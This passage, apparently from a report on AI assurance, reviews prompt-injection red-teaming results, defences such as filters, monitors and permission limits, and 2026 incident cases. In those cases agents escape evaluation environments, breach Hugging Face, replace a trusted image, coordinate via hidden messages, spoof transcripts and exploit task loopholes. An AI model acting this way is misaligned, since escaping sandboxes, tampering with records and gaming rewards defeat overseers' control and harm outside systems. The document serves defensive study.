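Its test for contaminated training data was much weaker. With a threshold set to give 5% false alarms, the test detected 50% of the contaminated items. But the detection rate in the control condition was 27%, when it should have been about 5% because there was nothing to detect. With only 30 items, much of the difference could be noise. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such tests to decide what to investigate, not to approve a model.

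AIRS also records almost nothing about where training data came from. Its only field that directly describes the training data is an optional one for the cutoff date. The scheme omits tools, retrieval stores and deployment too, so the refund assistant could have all 41 fields filled in correctly and still accept other customers' order numbers.

The mail-order company could still use a short list of versions and hashes. If a release of the downloaded model is reported to have a backdoor, an engineer with the list can check in a few minutes whether the company uses that release. Without the list, the engineer may have to search every server while the assistant continues to issue refunds.

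## Experiments on red teaming, defences and system design

Even if the mail-order company vets its tickets, accepts only safe file formats and keeps a list of every version, a well-worded request could still get its assistant to refund a stranger's order. Someone has to attack the assistant to find out whether it does. Researchers have run large experiments of this kind on language models, so the results below don't have to be extrapolated from conventional software. But most of them measure how often attacks work in a simulated setting rather than how much money anyone loses.

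### Two scores for the same model

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Agent hijacking is a form of prompt injection in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent reads while working for a user. The study tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test suite with simulated office, travel, banking and chat tools, and counted a hijacking as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task.

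The strongest attack already in the suite worked 11% of the time. A red team from the American institute and its British counterpart then used a random selection of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time on office tasks the team had set aside for testing.

The model was the same in both measurements. A success rate depends on both the attacker and the system, and developers have usually had a chance to prepare for attacks that are already public. Testing on fresh tasks makes it unlikely that the new attacks worked only because of quirks in the tasks used to write them. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system.

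The model is two years old, so the 81% figure is weak evidence about current models. But any company that receives a low figure today should ask whether the testers wrote new attacks for its system or reused old ones.

Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five kinds of malicious task, from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had worked even 10% of the time, 25 attempts would have produced at least one success in 93% of cases. Some attacks therefore probably had almost no chance of working, while others were nearly certain to work. CAISI also recommends reporting each task separately, because an average gives equal weight to sending a harmless email and running a malicious program.

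### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

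For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and ran it with a large amount of computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring program. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
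|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on the first two, 98% on RPO |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, 96% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% on the first three, 71% on PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, 95% |

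These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different tasks for different defences. Comparing the rates with results from fixed tests is more informative. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues achieved a 96% success rate in the same setting. MELON depended partly on secrecy, but the attack on it succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

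Computer scientists had seen this before with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

A defence that stops amateurs has some value, since a thief after a few refunds is unlikely to rent a cluster of computers. But people in the competition succeeded with only limited information about the systems they were attacking. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%. This doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program, because it compares the combined results of hundreds of people with those of one program. Amateurs can also copy an attack in seconds, even if it took weeks to develop.

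If the mail-order company pays for a red-team exercise, the record should include how long the testers worked, how many attempts they made, whether they knew about every filter, and whether they could revise their attacks after a failure. Without those details, the managers cannot judge whether a result of 11% would have been 81% under different test conditions.

### What large competitions add

A competition can attract hundreds of testers, many more than a company can hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times in a month. More than 62,000 of these attacks succeeded, and every model broke its rules at least once in every type of scenario.

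Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. This suggests that testers of the refund assistant should spend much of their time on uploaded documents.

Zou and colleagues then selected some of the best attacks and replayed them. A single query produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. These attacks had already worked before, so an attacker without them would need more than ten attempts.

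*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in late 2025 that was harder to win. An attack counted as successful only if it met all the criteria for its scenario, which usually meant that the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user no sign of it. Across 13 models, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

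Even when only 0.5% of attempts succeed, a large share of scenarios can be vulnerable. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results (35%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rate per attempt might matter to a customer-service manager because it affects how many attacks the company faces before one works. The number of vulnerable scenarios matters against a determined thief, who needs only one profitable scenario.

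Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. This may overstate how quickly participants found new weaknesses, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with a few words changed counted again. The sample of 2,679 attacks that they later analysed included 63 closely similar ones from a single participant, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. As with the students who searched OpenMRS, the number of distinct problems is probably much smaller than the number of reports.

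The competition also showed that attacks that break one model can work on others. The 44 sampled attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A company that runs a less resistant model should therefore expect some attacks developed against a more resistant one to work on its own.

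In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, which helped with the analysis, recommends such competitions because models can become resistant to known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. It also argues that the large differences between models can help buyers choose. This seems right for large differences, but small ones are harder to trust because participants could switch between models and their effort was uneven.

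Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each valid report about its product, use a similar incentive. The competition that Zou and colleagues describe had a prize pool of $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, and the late-2025 competition had $40,000, or less than $5. These amounts are low partly because most of the participants' time went unpaid, and we cannot use them to predict what a bounty on the refund assistant would cost or find. Participants in the late-2025 competition knew the exact action they had to trigger and saw the conversation before writing their attack. An outsider attacking a real shop would have to work out both, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that take a single turn.

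### Whether fixing the findings makes the next attack harder

A list of 8,648 successful attacks improves security only if someone acts on it. For a model, the usual repair is adversarial training, which means training the model on the attacks until it ignores them and carries out the user's task. It is hard to know whether this helps against attacks the model has not seen.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether a more successful red team produces better training material. They ran two automated attack generators against two small open models on one benchmark, trained the models on the resulting attacks, and tested them on a different benchmark with three other attack methods. Against one model, Qwen3-4B, the first generator succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and the second on 33%. After one type of training, the version trained on the more successful generator's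 attacks did worse. The strongest of the three new attacks succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the version trained on the other generator's attacks.

He and colleagues think that the more successful generator had found a few tricks and repeated them in different words. Their evidence is suggestive, but the test had only 40 tasks, so the two rates represent 19 and 11 successes. In the other three comparisons the generators differed by only one or two tasks, and in one of them the order was reversed. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that more findings always lead to a better repair, but it doesn't show that they make a repair worse.

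The loss of usefulness was clearer. He and colleagues tried two types of training, one that had the model imitate recorded correct actions and another that rewarded it for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker. Imitation led to lower attack success rates in all four comparisons, so a company that looked only at those rates would have chosen it. But it also left the model completing fewer ordinary tasks in all four. In the worst case, the share that Llama-3.1-8B completed fell from 40% to 15%.

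The method that He and colleagues propose rewards the attack generator for finding new strategies. They report that adaptive attacks on the retrained models succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time, and that the models' usefulness stayed close to the original level. They tested the method themselves, on small models, so an outside team should try to break it before anyone relies on those figures.

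OpenAI has tried something similar on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack other models, with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the later training of its main products. They then included its attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. In one test, they trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held back the stronger half. They also held back one data set from each type of task and all attacks on coding agents.

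GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these held-out tests. Its best result was 89%, but in the hardest tests a large minority of strong attacks still worked. In a separate exercise based on the late-2025 competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. None of the human-written attacks from the competition data worked against GPT-5.6.

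This is the best evidence so far that fixing what a red team finds can lower attack success on fresh tests, but it warrants caution. GPT-Red both supplied the training attacks and ran the exercise with the 4% result, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. The human attacks predated the GPT-5.6 test and were not written for that model. GPT-5.6 also differs from its predecessors in many ways besides this training.

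In a smaller experiment on that last problem, Wallace and colleagues compared versions of a smaller model trained against different attackers. Training against an attacker that kept learning as the defender improved produced a more robust defender, on held-out tests, than training against attackers that never learned. Together with He and colleagues' results, this suggests that the attacks in training need to keep changing. Wallace and colleagues also noticed that an attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders.

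An independent test would require OpenAI to supply a model identical to GPT-5.6 except that its training left out GPT-Red's attacks. The testers would then recruit new human attackers, give them both models without revealing which was which, and count the successful attacks on each.

### What filters and monitors contribute

Tools such as filters are worth considering because many companies cannot retrain a model. A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that classifies each input or output as safe or unsafe. A company can install one quickly without changing the main model.

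Filters can look very effective when tested on a fixed set of old attacks, and layered filters can look even more effective. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but the mistakes are usually related. Three of the four filters in Nasr and colleagues' study were small models of the same type, trained on similar collections of known attacks. Wording that gets past one will often get past the next, and the researchers' attacks still succeeded against several filters combined.

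PIGuard did somewhat better than the other filters, with the automated attack failing on 29% of tasks. The researchers also gave the attacker each filter's confidence score, which a company can keep secret. A stricter filter would block honest customers too, because many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary business messages. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers and should be one part of a broader defence. That limited protection is still useful for the refund assistant, which will probably face far more amateurs than experts.

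A monitor, which watches the running system and alerts staff, has more chances to catch an attacker who has to try many times. The success rates above do not capture this advantage. Suppose a thief fails 200 times before getting one refund, and a monitor flags only 2% of failed attempts. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Even a poor monitor could therefore stop the theft if someone reads the alert and blocks the account in time.

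The thief can avoid this by practising on a different model. The mail-order company's assistant is a fine-tuned copy of a published model, so anyone can download the original and make the first 199 attempts on it privately. The competition results suggest that an attack developed on one model will often work on another, and these two are closely related. The company should rely on the monitor only to catch careless thieves, and should design the system to withstand thieves who have practised privately.

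### Designing for a model that has been fooled

Even the most robust models in these experiments occasionally follow a malicious instruction. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and trying to limit the damage it can do. Choosing a design on this basis is also an assurance activity, because the aim is to rule out certain failures before anyone attacks.

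The reasoning is easiest to see in a rough formula for what an attacker can expect to steal:

expected loss = *N* × *p* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt works, and *L* the loss from each success. Adversarial training and filters reduce *p*, but a skilled attacker can often raise it again. Limits on what the system can do reduce *L*, and if ordinary software enforces those limits, an attacker cannot change them by rewording an invoice.

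Such limits are possible because a language model can't pay anyone by itself. As Rescorla explains, the model produces a structured request that names a tool, and conventional software reads the request and runs the tool. That software can check the request and refuse it, and so can the payment system.

An AI agent made by Andon Labs ran the vending machine business in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red three tasks: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red completed all three with a message that appeared to come from an administrator. Conventional software can check whether a message comes from an administrator without relying on the model's judgement. It can also set a minimum price closer to what the item cost.

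Restricting an agent's permissions also blocks legitimate work when the harmful action is one the agent needs for its job. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions of this kind. In one scenario, the attacker's goal was to make an agent sorting emails mark a message about an important contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. Removing the agent's permission to mark emails as read would prevent this, but would also make it a worse email assistant.

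CaMeL, a design from 2025, addresses part of this problem by controlling how data moves through the system. The agent's plan for using its tools is a program in a restricted version of Python. Conventional software then checks each tool call against a policy that depends on where the data in the call came from. The model does not change, so a company can use this approach with a model it cannot retrain.

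*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with sandboxing, which confines a program to certain system resources. A sandbox that lets an agent send email will also let a hijacked agent email private files to an attacker. A policy based on data origin can allow the email but block attachments from a private folder. The same paper warns that some features of Python make such programs hard to analyse before they run, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can go. Developers also have to review and test the checking layer like any other software.

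Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted data from controlling what an agent does, citing attacks that worked across many models. Their competition did not compare systems with and without such a design, and none of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was of this type. The case for limiting permissions therefore depends mostly on how software works, much like the case for data-only model files. If the payment system always refuses refunds on other people's orders, a manipulated model cannot issue one. We don't need an experiment to know this, but we do need to check that the system always refuses.

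### Limits on the refund tool

In the attack described earlier, a customer uploads an invoice with hidden white text that tells the assistant to refund the last ten orders in full. Separating the customer's instructions from the document's contents helps when the customer is honest and the document comes from someone else. It does not solve the problem here, because the customer is the thief and could type the same instruction into the chat. Most of the experiments above assume an honest user and malicious data, so the company cannot simply copy their defences.

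The company should treat everything from the customer as untrusted, including the chat, and take authority only from its own records. A suitable policy for the refund function might be:

- The order number must come from the company's list of orders for the account that is logged in.
- The amount must come from the order record, with a limit of $50 per account per month.
- The money must go back to the card that paid.
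- Anything else goes to a member of staff.

Suppose the hidden text fools the model into requesting ten refunds on strangers' orders. The software refuses all ten because none of the orders belongs to the logged-in account. If the thief asks for refunds on their own orders, the assistant may pay out up to $50 that month. Someone with 20 accounts could get $1,000, but would first have had to buy at least that much from the company. Customers can still get refunds within these limits by lying, such as by claiming that a working kettle arrived broken.

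Honest customers will also run into these limits. Someone may want to return a gift that a relative ordered, or may have closed the card that paid. If this happens with 4% of 10,000 refund requests a month, staff will have 400 cases to handle, which will take about 33 hours at five minutes each. The company can compare the cost of that work with what it might lose, and raise the $50 limit if most of the cases turn out to be harmless. It should be much more reluctant to relax the rule about who owns the order.

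Testing these limits takes less ingenuity than testing the model, because the engineers don't have to find a way to fool it. They can replace the model with a short script that requests every refund a fooled assistant might request, including strangers' orders, negative amounts, foreign currencies and a hundred refunds at once. The results should be the same every time, and the engineers can rerun the script whenever someone edits the connecting code or the permissions. The script would also catch the foreign-currency bug that skips the refund limit.

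## What incident investigations show about missing practices

Unlike most experimenters, incident investigators start from a real failure. They reconstruct the steps that led to it, ask which practice could have blocked or exposed each one, and check whether the organisation was using that practice. They cannot rerun the incident with the practice added, so their conclusions always involve some guesswork.

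Investigators also need to distinguish practices that were missing from practices that failed. If a thief drains the mail-order company's refund account over a weekend, the company may have had no alarm, or it may have had one that the person on call ignored. Adding an alarm would help only in the first case.

### Three attacks on conventional software

*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) examined three attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders got into a software company's build system and hid malicious code in updates that thousands of customers installed in 2020. Log4j, a widely used logging library, had contained a serious vulnerability since 2013, which many attackers exploited after it became public in December 2021. In the XZ Utils attack, someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of a compression tool, then added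 a backdoor in February 2024.

Hamer and colleagues read 106 reports on the three attacks and listed what the attackers did. They labelled each action using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 203 attack techniques, and found 114 of them, including 12 that appeared in all three. They then matched the techniques with 73 security tasks from ten frameworks, including the BSIMM, the OpenSSF Scorecard and NIST's general framework for secure development.

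Matching techniques to tasks is the least certain step because there are 14,819 possible pairs. Hamer and colleagues collected suggested pairs from four sources: existing links between frameworks, a language model's judgements, the catalogue's list of remedies, and the 106 reports. They kept only the pairs that appeared in at least three of the four sources, which left 235 of the 4,366 suggested.

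A task's score is the number of attacks it applies to multiplied by the number of techniques it addresses. The technique counts in the table follow from the scores.

| Task | Score | Attacks | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access according to a person's role | 90 | 3 | 30 |
| Monitor systems | 87 | 3 | 29 |
| Protect network boundaries | 75 | 3 | 25 |
| Monitor changes to configuration settings | 33 | 3 | 11 |
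| Scan development and build environments | 27 | 3 | 9 |
| Update dependencies | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Review the design for security | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Control how information flows | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Protect stored information | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Fix vulnerabilities in order of risk | 12 | 3 | 4 |

All ten frameworks lacked three useful tasks: scanning environments for malware and odd behaviour, supporting the open-source projects a company depends on, and arranging partnerships for responding to attacks. NIST's general framework contained 51% to 59% of the relevant tasks, depending on the attack, but none of the top five. Booth and colleagues' version for AI fills part of that gap by adding continuous monitoring of development environments.

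### How far to trust the ranking

The score is higher for tasks that address many techniques, but a defender can stop an attack by blocking just one essential step. Suppose an attack needs ten steps. A broad task has a 20% chance of blocking each of six steps, and a narrow task has a 90% chance of blocking one. The broad task would stop the attack about 74% of the time (1 − 0.8^6), compared with 90% for the narrow one, but would score six times as high.

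A task also scores points even if the victims were already doing it. For example, Log4j's developers reviewed and accepted the change that introduced the vulnerability. Jia Tan was a maintainer, so limiting access by role would still have let them add code to XZ Utils, although it might have limited the damage at organisations that used the tool.

Most of the suggested matches come from earlier expert advice, so the ranking partly repeats that advice. The ranking also covers only the attack steps that investigators could reconstruct. When Hamer and colleagues wrote, nobody knew how the SolarWinds intruders had got their malware into the build system, and a practice that would have kept them out might rank first.

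Hamer and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how effective the tasks are. Their best evidence of an actual effect comes from XZ Utils, where Debian and some other Linux distributors released updates in stages, so fewer systems received the backdoor before Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, noticed its poor performance and reported it.

### Five AI cases from 2026

The next table applies the same reading to AI development. It relies mainly on the companies' own accounts: OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The details of the September case come from The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

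| Case | Artifact that failed | Activity that might have caught it | Was it in place? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Evaluation environment | Design review of routes out, and monitoring that leads staff to stop a test | Monitoring raised alarms, but staff let testing continue | Fewer privileges, tighter network limits, wider monitoring |
| Agents replace a trusted software image, July | OpenAI's package cache | Checking a signature or hash before use | Apparently not | OpenAI removed the package service from the environment |
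| Claude models enter real systems, disclosed in July | An outside evaluator's environment | Checking the settings before each test | Not as a required step | Checks before testing, written limits, live monitoring |
| Anthropic trains models on flawed tasks, spring | Training environments | Reviewing each environment | Yes, but reviewers fell behind | A month-long freeze and fresh approval of repaired environments |
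| OpenAI's agent reaches the internet, September | Training environment | Testing the network restrictions | Partly, since OpenAI was already strengthening them | An 11-day pause and further safeguards |

### Alarms that did not stop the test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. Agents got out by exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities in a shared service that supplied software packages inside that environment. They then used passwords and access tokens that other people had left exposed online, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to copy four private code repositories.

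OpenAI's staff had several opportunities to intervene:

- In May, agents began leaving one another messages in the package service. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the service unavailable, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
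- Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next morning.

The July repair treated the problem as a bug, but it was at least partly a design flaw. An environment that was supposed to be isolated depended on a complicated service with an outside connection, so closing one hole left the agents free to look for another. A design reviewer who wrote down the assumption "nobody can use this service to get out" might have questioned it. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, so a reviewer in April might have made the same assumption.

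OpenAI's monitoring also concentrated on other systems. In its August account of the changes, the company says it had focused on internal deployments and the training of its leading models, which it considered the highest-risk work.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut back permanent access privileges, tightened network limits, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and monitored far more activity. These measures closely match the top three tasks in Hamer and colleagues' ranking. The match is mild support for the ranking at best, because access, monitoring and network boundaries are such broad categories that they would fit almost any intrusion.

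A change to the rules for responders may matter more. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, responders had an alarm and a correct idea of its source, but they let the test continue. The new rule might have changed that decision, whereas a more sensitive monitor would not have.

The wider monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20% to the computing used by the models it watches.

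### Tasks that nobody could solve

ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

This suggests a low-effort assurance practice of confirming that each task has a solution before giving it to an agent. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to do this, because agents often look for workarounds when they cannot complete a task. However, OpenAI's figures do not separate impossible tasks from very hard ones, and agents were also more likely to join the message board when they had longer to work. Removing the impossible tasks might have reduced the problem without ending it.

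Which practice was missing depends on the agents' motive. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. If he is right, the missing practice was checking the scoring program for loopholes before the test, and hiding the answers better would have done little.

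### A substituted software image

The package service also held container images, bundles of software that a computer uses to set up a working environment. In July, agents replaced the contents of one trusted image in the service's cache with their own. This compromised the supply chain, but OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the substitute.

OpenAI says its evaluation system could have fetched and run the substitute image automatically, which implies that no effective check would have stopped it. Comparing the image's hash with a trusted value stored elsewhere would probably have revealed the change, as it did in Nathanson and colleagues' test.

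OpenAI has since removed the package service from the environment and reported the vulnerability to the service's developer. These steps deal with the immediate problem, but the published plan emphasizes isolating or replacing shared services more than verifying what they supply. A replacement service could still deliver an altered image if nobody checks the image.

### A single setting at an outside evaluator

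Anthropic's three incidents had a simpler cause. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, and Claude models used it to get into real computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they may have concluded that the real systems were part of the exercise. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's settings. It now asks evaluators to verify those settings before every evaluation, state what each test covers and monitor tests as they run. Prompts should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than claim that it can't, because the instruction still applies if the settings are wrong.

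In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. Checking the settings would not have helped, because the access was intentional. Preventing the actions would have required limits on what the model could do with that access, or a monitor able to stop the test.

From April, Anthropic had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced permanent access to sensitive systems and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. But it says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside partners.

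### Flawed training tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for succeeding, even through a loophole. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, so it froze changes for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as loopholes, broken tasks and wrong settings.

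Review still depended on people acting on the warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. Similarly, OpenAI's staff let a test run after an alarm.

Anthropic suspected that these flaws contributed to the July incidents and tested part of that explanation. It trained a model on 80 real environments with loopholes, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems. The same model without this training misbehaved less, and so did several of Anthropic's public models.

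This is much stronger evidence than the usual argument from hindsight, because Anthropic changed the suspected cause and observed the result. But all 80 environments had loopholes, a far higher concentration than in normal training, and another language model simulated the results of the model's actions. A closer comparison would be to train a second copy of the model on repaired versions of the same environments. The experiment supports reviewing training tasks, but it cannot show how many real incidents the review prevented.

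### Whether the repairs worked

On 20 September, after OpenAI had introduced new measures, a model in training got onto the live internet. According to The Tribune, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, agents had been on the internet for more than 11 days before responders began stopping the tests.

Detection seems to have improved greatly, but prevention failed again. This before-and-after comparison has one event on each side, and the events involved different models and different ways out. It is still better evidence than a list of new controls, because the designers of the monitoring had not seen the September incident when they built it.

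OpenAI also replayed the July incident against its new monitoring. It says the system would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This evidence is less convincing because the designers knew what to look for, as they do when filters are tested against old attacks. A monitor that raised an alarm every half hour would have done equally well, so judging the result also requires the false-alarm rate.

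The replay also assumes that someone would have acted on the alert. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since made that easier by adding a central control that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, OpenAI describes rebuilding the environment and using its strongest models to attack it. The models found further weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. These findings are a good argument for red teaming the environment as well as the model, since OpenAI could repair the weaknesses before resuming the affected work. They are also a reason not to treat the rebuilt environment as finished.

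By November, OpenAI had concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should train its leading models without live internet access but not rely on isolation alone. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

### Were test and training environments the neglected artifact?

All five cases involve environments where developers train or evaluate models, or services that support those environments. Of the frameworks compared earlier, only Booth and colleagues' guidance specifically covers test environments. This pattern could suggest, but does not establish, that companies protected their products and overlooked the environments where they train and test models.

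The pattern looks stronger than it is, partly because of detection bias. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's July investigation, so Anthropic was looking for a similar problem.

Evaluations are also riskier by design, because developers turn off safeguards, give agents difficult security tasks and run them thousands of times. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. Evaluations would therefore probably have more incidents even if companies took equal care everywhere.

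Models have also misbehaved in ordinary use. In an account of its long-running models, OpenAI describes replaying cases from internal deployment in which a model had taken misaligned actions. Improved monitoring caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity.

The cases indicate that these environments had less protection than their models' abilities called for, and that people responsible for security did not always treat them as systems that could harm outsiders. That is enough reason to include them among the artifacts to review, although "unassured" is too strong a word for an environment with network restrictions, monitoring and an on-call team.

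### What case reports leave out

Nobody knows how many companies had the same gaps and no incident. Imagine 40 companies that run security evaluations, of which 36 never check their environment's settings before a test. Three companies have an incident, and none of the three had checked. If incidents struck companies at random, the chance of that result would be about 72%, so it is weak evidence that checking helps. If only 20 of the 40 skipped the check, the chance would be under 12%, and the same three incidents would be much stronger evidence.

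Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) correctly reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. But to judge the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, we would need to know how many similar alarms staff had investigated that month. It would be a fairly ordinary mistake if 200 earlier alarms had been harmless, and a careless one if there had been only two.

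People also draw different lessons from the same events. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) attributes the breach to poor incident response. Anthropic took the incident as a reason to strengthen isolation. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These explanations are compatible, but each points to a different practice, and a company that can afford only one cannot choose between them based on a single incident.

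The developer also usually controls the evidence, though OpenAI did invite outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety research groups. It says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

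But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, while the web version of their report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May. The weeks when staff could have prevented the attack are at least as important for identifying missing practices as the days when it happened.

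Even the raw records may be unreliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements may concern different records, but they are a good reason to store a separate copy of the records that agents cannot edit.

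### Records that would make better comparisons

Even a complete database of incidents would leave out companies where nothing went wrong. A case-control study could fill that gap by comparing incidents with similar activities that ended safely.

Suppose regulators collect records of 20 evaluations that had an incident and 80 similar ones that did not. Nobody had checked the environment's settings in 15 of the 20 evaluations with incidents and 30 of the 80 without. The odds of a missing check are 15 to 5 in the first group and 30 to 50 in the second, so the odds ratio is 3 / 0.6 = 5. Confounding could explain some of the difference, but regulators could not estimate the odds ratio from incident reports without a comparison group.

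Mandatory reporting could supply the incidents, and audits could supply the comparisons, if both record which practices were in use. A rule that requires reports only of serious harm would miss events such as the substituted image that nobody ran. A rule that covers only released models could also miss the July attack, because a model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May to address Californian and European rules, applies the company's risk process to externally deployed models, but to internal models only in some cases.

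METR wants independent investigators to examine root causes. The Decoder reports that METR's questions include which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

Documents written before an incident would help investigators reduce hindsight bias. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model continues. It describes full safety cases as a goal, because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear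 plants.

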